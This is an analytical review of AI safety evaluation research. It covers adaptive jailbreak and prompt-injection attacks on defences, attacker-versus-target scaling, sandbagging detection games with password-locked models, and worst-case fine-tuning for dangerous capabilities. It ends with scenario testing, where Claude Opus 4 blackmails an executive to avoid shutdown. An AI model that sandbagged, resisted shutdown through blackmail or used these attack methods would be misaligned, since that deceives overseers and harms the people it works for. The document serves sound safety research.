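In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations used adaptive search to re-test 12 defences. Some of these aim to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in an email, web page or file for the model to read. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

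Three of the defences change the prompt. Two of these are Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks with planted instructions, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences on three of the four models tested.

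Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. The attack success rate against one of them, MetaSecAlign, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive search, and the other two failed completely. Four more defences are filters that inspect inputs or outputs. Three of these let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

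The last two defenses rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how it worked and 95% of the time with one.

The results for two of the models on AgentDojo show how little the fixed test measured:

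| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
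| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack gave a perfect result every time, even when there was no defence. An evaluator who used only that attack could not have told whether any defence helped.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the people, because any one person's success counted, while the search had a single run. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

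Success rates per submission were much lower. In one scenario, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions got past GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. The system would look strong if an evaluator reported that rate, and weak if the evaluator reported whether anyone had broken it. The rates also depended heavily on who submitted attacks. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, though the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

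The study's results can't be used to rank the 12 defences. For each one, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best, and they generally kept the benchmark from the original paper. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In practice the search often needed few queries. In the AgentDojo scenarios where it succeeded, the median ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

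### Adaptive tests in 2026

More recent models also do much worse under adaptive attack. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, planted instructions in forum posts that an agent would read while using a computer. After each failure, an analyst model diagnosed why the attack had failed and added a general lesson to a library for later attempts. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction and finished the user's task. A program checked both by inspecting the computer's files and settings.

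On 50 cases, the benchmark's fixed instruction succeeded 4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and never against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The adaptive attacker succeeded 24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini, but it had up to ten attempts per case, so some of the gap may come from repetition. Lessons from attacking an older Claude model also improved attacks on both models, and independent attempts could not have produced that improvement.

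*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that browse the web. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise a misleading pop-up. On average, it got the agent to complete a harmful action, such as entering a password or downloading a malicious file, about 92% of the time.

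*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. A tree search, which develops several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on the two models tested with them. Each request was tried with six disguises, and each try counted as a separate attempt. Even if every success had come from a different request, the disguises would have worked on only about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8.

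In contrast, *AMT-X* (2026) reports success rates of 97.6% to 100% for a multi-turn attack against six recent models. Part of the difference comes from scoring. *AMT-X* could count an answer as a success if it contained a single critical item of usable information, while Franco required four of five judge models to agree that an answer was harmful. The *AMT-X* figures also come from only 42 attacks per run. A stricter rule that required complete working detail cut the *AMT-X* rate by 19 to 33 percentage points, but it was still at least 66.7%. Readers can therefore infer very little about the strength of a search from the word "adaptive" alone.

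### When the target outgrows the attacker

The strength of an adaptive search also depends on the ability of whoever runs it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the safety training from 22 models so that the models would agree to act as attackers. The attackers used four established methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts at each, and the researchers kept the best method for each pair.

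As a measure of general capability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Better attackers succeeded more often. Success declined slowly as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then fell rapidly once the target pulled ahead. They describe the relationship with the logit, which turns a proportion *x* into ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, the typical curve is

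logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)) − 0.79

An attacker that scores 62% would succeed on about 68% of requests to a target that scores 40%. The same attacker would succeed on 31% of requests if the target also scores 62%, 9% if it scores 80%, and 2% if it scores 90%.

If a developer uses the same red team year after year and its success rate falls, the rate alone doesn't show whether the models have become safer or the red team can no longer keep up. Xiong and colleagues, for example, broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 54% of cases and its successor Opus 4.8 in 24%. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become steadily less effective, but the forecast treats a person as a model with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, which is a very rough way to describe a skilled attacker.

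One way to separate the explanations is to test the same model with a better attacker. Wallace and colleagues did this using scenarios from a public competition in which people had attacked GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red, which started from GPT-5.5 and was trained extensively as an attacker, succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 or the humans. The human success rate had therefore understated how vulnerable GPT-5.1 was, at least in these scenarios. People may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

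When a search stops making progress, the target may have no more weaknesses to find, or the attacker may be too weak to find them. Franco found that most successes came within one or two refinements and that further steps added little. But the attackers were open models with about 30 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker might have gained more from the extra steps. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red as attackers on ten data-theft tasks. The two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Had the researchers used only GPT-5.5, the target would have looked more resistant than it was.

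The capability gap is a useful warning, but general capability is a poor substitute for measuring attack and defence directly. Newer models tend to have both higher test scores and more safety training, so the curve can't show how much each contributes. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta trained them. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that the curve may not hold for specially trained attackers. GPT-Red is one such attacker, and the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes others with only about a billion parameters that can break much larger models.

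Riegler and colleagues tested a team of small attacker models with 1.2 billion parameters each. By the manual count, 45.8% of the team's attacks on GPT-4o, a far larger model, produced usable harmful content. The same team got nothing usable from Claude Sonnet 4. *ACEA* (2026), a study of automated contests between attackers and defences, also found that results varied by target. With the same attacker and the weakest defence, the success rate was zero against one model and 70% against another, though each figure rests on only about 30 rounds. Safety training seems to matter a great deal even when the attacker is much less capable than the target.

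Attackers improve as well. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models general instructions to jailbreak nine other models. They left the attacking models to plan and hold the conversations, and reported an overall success rate of 97.14% across all attacker-target combinations. This pooled figure doesn't show how each target fared, but the result does show that an attacker no longer needs much expertise to run an adaptive search. An unchanged model that could resist the attackers available at its release may be unable to resist those available a year later.

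### Whether enough search breaks any model

Many researchers suspect that every model will give way to a sufficiently strong search. The best-known theoretical support is the theorem by Wolf, which treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Each sentence receives a behaviour score from −1 to +1. The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that the two components remain distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence drawn from P₋ adds, on average, more than a fixed amount β to the log odds that the text came from P₋.

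A prompt written in the style of the bad component therefore works like accumulating evidence. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β or more, until the model behaves almost as if P₊ weren't there. For any small margin ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than about this many sentences:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Suppose α is one in 66 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. These values of α and β lie within the ranges Wolf estimated for Llama models. Five sentences are then enough for an attack. Training that made α a million times smaller would add fewer than three more. Keeping the best-behaved of *n* sampled answers doesn't help much either, since it adds only ln(*n*)/β sentences.

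Wolf tested the idea on Llama 2 13B by training a copy to be disagreeable and prompting the original with the copy's text. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences. This is evidence that the mechanism works for a mild personality trait in an old model, but it is much weaker evidence about detailed instructions for a weapon, partly because the theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes.

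The proof also depends heavily on the assumption that P₋ stays bad after every prompt. A model might have components that behave badly in some contexts but none that does so in all of them, and the proof wouldn't apply to it. Nobody can extract the true components from a real model to check, so Wolf used a retrained copy in their place.

Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem does not bound the number of queries or the money an attacker needs to find such a prompt. It also describes a model on its own, whereas a company can add filters, limit the length of prompts or close the accounts of people who keep trying. Wolf notes that a length limit could in principle protect a well-aligned model, because a smaller α requires a longer prompt. The theorem would also not apply to a system with a filter that blocked every harmful answer, but real filters make mistakes and an adaptive attacker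 will look for them.

Experimental results are mixed. In one of the clearest cases of a strong search mostly failing, Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained using GPT-Red's attacks. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded in the competition scenarios, even though it could query the model and revise its attacks. None of the attacks that people had written for the original competition succeeded when the researchers replayed them.

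GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, the same attacker that tested it, so the result doesn't prove general robustness. On attacks and types of task that the researchers had kept out of training, the model resisted between just over half and 89% of the time. Those rates may understate its robustness, because most of the attacks were chosen for having worked before and some apparent failures may be scoring errors. Even so, an attacker with a different style might do better than GPT-Red did.

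Government testers have also reported strong resistance to jailbreaks. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models after someone reported a jailbreak, then lifted the restriction at the end of the month. According to Riegler and colleagues, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is some evidence that the safeguards work, but nobody can compare it with other results without a success rate and a budget.

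The evidence so far supports the claim that a determined attacker can make almost any general-purpose model fail at something, but not the stronger claim that a search of practical size will succeed on every request. In Franco's study, the tree search failed on more than 90% of the requests against each model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, at least 19% of the adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini failed with each defence, although the researchers expect that most of these would succeed with a larger search.

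Some systems can rule out a particular attack by design. In a "plan-then-execute" agent, the model decides which steps to take before it reads any untrusted material, so planted instructions can't change the plan. The researchers left such defences out of their AgentDojo tests because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. All 12 defences they tested failed, but that sample excludes some of the strongest candidates. Plan-then-execute agents suit only a limited range of tasks, since many tasks require a plan that depends on what the agent reads. Where the design fits the task, an evaluator can rule out a change to the plan without searching for one.

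## Drawing out dangerous capabilities

An attack success rate measures how often a model will do something harmful, but not how well it could do it. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that after further training, partly to remove the refusals, the model outscored human experts on the same questions.

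The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets in a test and the score it could get with better methods. Refusals, a poor prompt, missing tools, weak scaffolding or a short time limit can lower a score, and a model may underperform on purpose. An evaluator who attributes the low score to a lack of ability gives false reassurance.

### How much effort is enough

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says evaluators should aim to find the score a model could reach with as much extra effort as a motivated bad actor would put in. That effort can include fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), better prompts and more computing power while the model runs.

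DeepMind gives several reasons for this effort. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. Even without the weights, outsiders may find a better way to draw out capabilities after release, and the developer will then have released the model with too few safeguards. DeepMind cites a case in which researchers raised scores on a security benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques that included tools and step-by-step reasoning.

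But DeepMind admits that there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done", because elicitation can always be improved further. It thinks that trying to outdo every likely attacker is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and it leaves open how much elicitation is right.

The standard also depends on who might misuse the capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) covers models that might pursue harmful goals of their own, so there is no outside attacker whose budget an evaluator could match. Its standard is that evaluators get close to the model's maximum capability, or know how to extrapolate to it. A fixed checklist can't guarantee this because elicitation techniques improve too quickly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers document their elicitation and let independent reviewers examine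 it along with transcripts of the runs, which would at least show outsiders how hard the developer had searched.

### Run length and spending

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model can process during a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied this limit in its tests of hacking skills. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in the suite takes a person about 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation.

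Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

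Extra tokens barely help in some subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
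| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Raising the limit for HealthBench more than 600-fold produced almost no gain, so longer runs probably don't help with that test and set-up. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is weaker evidence of a ceiling, because the limit less than doubled and was already generous. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when going from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

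McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers per run, and counted a run as successful if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9 points when they didn't. The larger gain may be relevant to hacking, because a hacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked, while someone who asks a model for an unknown fact gets no such feedback. A language model graded these answers, so its false positives could also have accumulated over repeated submissions.

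Long runs can be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on two simulated attacks by up to 59%. The paper notes that an operator needs no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

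AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a token limit by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong, so the cost per success is lowest somewhere in between. But a limit chosen this way may not reveal everything the model can do. AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used all its tokens, the short runs would use 40 million tokens per success and the long ones about 167 million. An attacker would save money with short runs, but those runs would never solve a task that needs more than 2 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

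A low token limit can still help compare models. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap for tracking progress because without it the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap and the simple scaffolding it uses understate what the models can do.

### A search that cost $100,000

Much larger budgets can produce results that a standard test would miss. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The attack reduced the expected work needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage.

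The one researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work. A test with a single copy might have ended when that copy dismissed the idea.

The prompt mattered more in a second project, an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At the end of the first runs, the model reported that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a good deal of prompting. The model then rewrote its own scaffolding to look for new ideas. After a few more prompts, none containing any cryptography, and about a billion tokens of output, it produced an attack 200 to 800 times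 faster than the previous best. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs could have cited the transcripts as evidence that the model lacked the ability.

According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the HAWK attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. This makes it more plausible that a long search was enough to find the attack. But the $100,000 is what each successful project cost, so it would understate the cost per success if other projects found nothing. The figure also leaves out the human work of checking results. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct.

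### Capabilities hidden behind a password

When a model scores badly, evaluators usually don't know whether it has a hidden ability, so they can't tell whether their methods would have found one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They distinguish between exhibiting a capability, which means performing well on typical prompts, and possessing it, which means performing well on some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it may ask a model to act as a professional translator but may not include a French dictionary.

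To hide coding ability, the researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good code. They also collected poor solutions from a much smaller model. They then trained the larger model on examples that showed a good solution when the prompt contained a password and a poor one otherwise. The finished model coded about as badly as the small one unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover its ability without the password, using its score with the password as the target.

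Fine-tuning on just one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one category of problem usually restored performance on the others, even when the researchers had locked each category with a different password.

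Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often well short of its performance with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. This is a problem for evaluators whose model is better at a task than anyone who could write the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had elicited Claude 3's dangerous capabilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions from that test.

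Reinforcement learning can help when an evaluator can recognise a correct answer but can't produce one. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in criticising code. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. If only one solution in 10,000 is correct, a batch of 640 has about a 6% chance of containing a correct one.

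These models may be easier to unlock than one that hides an ability for other reasons, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained them specifically to do the task well when given the password. In an experiment with very small models, those locked during their original training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, but the amount was still small.

### Auditing games for sandbagging

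Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at AISI to measure how well evaluators could detect it. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

Two of the models were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a weaker model on a wide range of tasks unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model hunts for a hidden string by solving security puzzles. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages. The third, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the blue team knew to be harmless, with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

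In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the models. It correctly suspected Oak, one of the two sandbaggers, but cleared Cedar, the other, and accused all three harmless models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could use training. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, one of the harmless models, but it also cleared Oak and still accused the other two harmless models, Baobab and Yew. The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

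The methods failed in different ways. The table includes some results that the researchers obtained only after the game.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Some suspicion | Frequent, including on Yew |
| Changing the prompt | Missed | Score rose 8 points | Some harmless models gained more than Cedar |
| Probes for deception | Detected | Missed | Baobab and Maple |
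| Training on one example of the same task | Detected | Score rose about 35 points, after the game | Baobab gained 10 points |
| Training on one example of another task | Detected | Missed | A trusted harmless model gained 10 points |
| Training the model not to refuse | Missed | Missed | None |

The blue team was 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew was functionally the same as the model the team was using as a trusted reference. The team had expected a larger model to perform better. It probably overstated its confidence throughout, because the rules required at least 90% for a win. It changed its mind about Oak partly because training on other tasks hadn't raised Oak's capture-the-flag score. Training on other tasks worked on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but couldn't expose a model that held back on one kind of task. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak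 on that kind of task.

The blue team had done much better in an earlier practice game. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. But that game was easier, because the harmless models had no strange habits and a sandbagger trained on answers from a model told to underperform sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. Success in an easy game is therefore weak evidence that a detection method will work against a careful opponent. Both games also had too few models to give reliable detection rates.

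After the game, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which might disrupt whatever was holding performance back. The best score with noise was on average 9% above the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 4% above it on tasks where none was. Part of both gains is probably luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed the normal score even if the noise does nothing.

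Some tests look for signs of deliberate failure in the pattern of a model's answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows one from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory loss. A person who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, and has about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) treats that habit as a possible warning sign, but acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers. Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model, so neither sign would be likely to expose it.

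*Propensities Please* (2026) tests a model on the same harmless questions with and without a note that labels them a dangerous-capability evaluation. A drop in score with the note can't come from a lack of knowledge. However, the researchers had instructed the model to underperform on such evaluations. The method would also miss a model that held back in both conditions or recognised that it was being given a paired test.

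Probes remain unreliable for detecting sandbagging. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that probes meant to detect sandbagging also flagged about 99% of examples from harmless fine-tuned models. Probes also generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another, according to the review of earlier work in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

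Taylor and colleagues conclude that, for now, developers should try to remove sandbagging rather than rely on detecting it. Training on a single correct example restored both sandbaggers' full performance on the task. A performance gain in a harmless model isn't a serious error for an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do, because it reveals performance that the first test missed. It is a false alarm only if the evaluator concludes that the model was hiding something.

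This remedy requires correct examples, or at least a way to recognise good work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concerns models that hold back on safety work itself, such as looking for flaws in code. Overseers of such work usually have no correct answers to check it against. A sufficiently capable model might also perform well whenever it detected training and keep underperforming elsewhere, a possibility that experiments with password-locked models do not test.

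### Revealing a capability or teaching it

Training can also give a model an ability it never had. With enough examples of a task, a developer can make any sufficiently large model good at it, so a high score after fine-tuning doesn't show what the model could do before. In the auditing game, training on one demonstration raised most models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. Oak improved by 13 points on the capture-the-flag exercises when given its password, but by about 35 points when trained on one demonstration, so most of the gain from training went beyond the ability the red team had hidden.

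Evaluators can reduce this problem by using very little data. One worked solution may show a model what kind of answer to give, but it can't contain much chemistry or programming. The tic-tac-toe result is an exception because one game contained the whole solution.

They can also test the model on problems that differ from the training examples. If training on algebra improves the model's geometry, memorised answers can't explain the gain. The gain may still come from a better general approach to problems, as it probably did when a single coding example improved the trusted model's reasoning score by 10 points.

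A third check is to give the same training to a weaker model known to lack the ability. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught them something. If only the stronger one improves, it more likely had the ability already, although stronger models may also learn faster from the same examples. Testing the method on a model with a deliberately hidden ability shows whether it can reveal one at all.

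Under DeepMind's standard, a developer has fully removed a capability if restoring it takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. By the same reasoning, if ten examples restore a skill that would normally take 10,000 to teach, most of the skill was probably still there.

Whether a taught ability should count depends on the threat model. If users can reach a model only through a company's website, they can't retrain it, so the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can already do. Anyone who downloads an open model can teach it whatever they have the data and money to teach.

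### Worst-case fine-tuning

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which most attackers would not have.

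They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and solve problems from specialist datasets, including one they built to target its main weakness, which was poor performance at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It improved substantially on many of the tests but remained worse than human experts at finding such errors.

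For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a set of professional-level ones for the final test. The score on these rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. The model failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. Other techniques, such as choosing the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker breaking into a live network would risk detection.

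They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned model was one point better than o3 on one of their biology tests and worse on the rest. It was generally the best of the open models in biology, but often by small margins. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the other open models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as it was before the extra training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach the High level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

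The researchers gave gpt-oss extensive extra training but didn't do the same for the other open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This unequal search makes the comparison with o3 more convincing, because gpt-oss usually scored lower despite the extra effort. But part of gpt-oss's lead over the other open models probably came from the extra training and tools. If those models had received the same treatment, the release might have appeared to add even less to what attackers could already do.

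The "worst case" was also limited by the methods of the time. The researchers used simple scaffolding and acknowledged that more elaborate software, or further training on text that OpenAI had filtered out, might have drawn out more capability. They found little benefit from extra computing while the model ran. That fits AISI and Irregular's finding that models began to make good use of much larger budgets only around November 2025, three months after the study. An evaluator who repeated the test with later tools might get a higher score from the same weights.

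Wallace, Watkins and colleagues themselves point out a further weakness of comparing a new model only with existing ones. If each open release is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass even if the series reaches a dangerous level. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well as how much risk it adds.

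## Searching for scenarios in which a model misbehaves

A model that can break into a network may never try to, so evaluators also test what models do when nobody is attacking them. Researchers call a model's tendency to act in a certain way its propensity. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether it will misbehave.

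To find out whether a model misbehaves, an evaluator puts it in a situation, such as an office job with access to the company's email, and watches what it does. The search is over possible situations, and someone has to choose which ones to test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

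### How selection inflates a rate

Suppose an evaluator writes 50 scenarios, and the model misbehaves 5% of the time in every one of them. The evaluator runs each scenario 20 times and reports the worst result. That result has a 55% chance of including at least four failures, a rate of 20% or more. The excess over 5% is luck, and it would mostly disappear if the evaluator ran the chosen scenario again.

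When scenarios really differ, rerunning the worst one doesn't show how often the model misbehaves across all of them. If the model never misbehaves in 49 scenarios and misbehaves 60% of the time in the fiftieth, a rerun of the fiftieth will give about 60% again, although the average over all 50 is 1.2%. Evaluators also revise their scenarios. If the model asks a manager for help instead of lying, they can make the manager unavailable, add a deadline and try again. After enough revisions, the measured rate depends on both the model's tendencies and how well the evaluator has fitted the scenario to the model.

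How often a behaviour occurs in real use depends on two things:

P(behaviour) = Σ P(situation) × P(behaviour | situation)

A search can find a scenario in which the model often misbehaves, but it gives almost no information about how often that scenario occurs in deployment. If the model misbehaves 60% of the time in the fiftieth scenario, and one deployment in a million resembles it, that scenario accounts for 0.6 failures per million deployments. Other scenarios may add more, so this is a minimum for the total.

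A single transcript of blackmail is enough to show that a model can blackmail someone, however many scenarios the evaluator discarded first. People can still disagree about whether the model acted on its own or did what the scenario prompted it to do.

### The blackmail experiments

That disagreement was about experiments Anthropic published in June 2025. Its researchers gave models the role of an AI agent at a fictional company, with a goal to pursue and access to internal emails. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that the company might shut the model down and that an executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Other scenarios tested whether models would commit corporate espionage or let someone die.

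According to The Jerusalem Post, Opus 4 engaged in blackmail or similar misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted. Models from other developers behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions. The 96% is the highest figure from scenarios that the researchers designed to put models under pressure, so it doesn't measure how likely Opus 4 would be to blackmail an ordinary employer.

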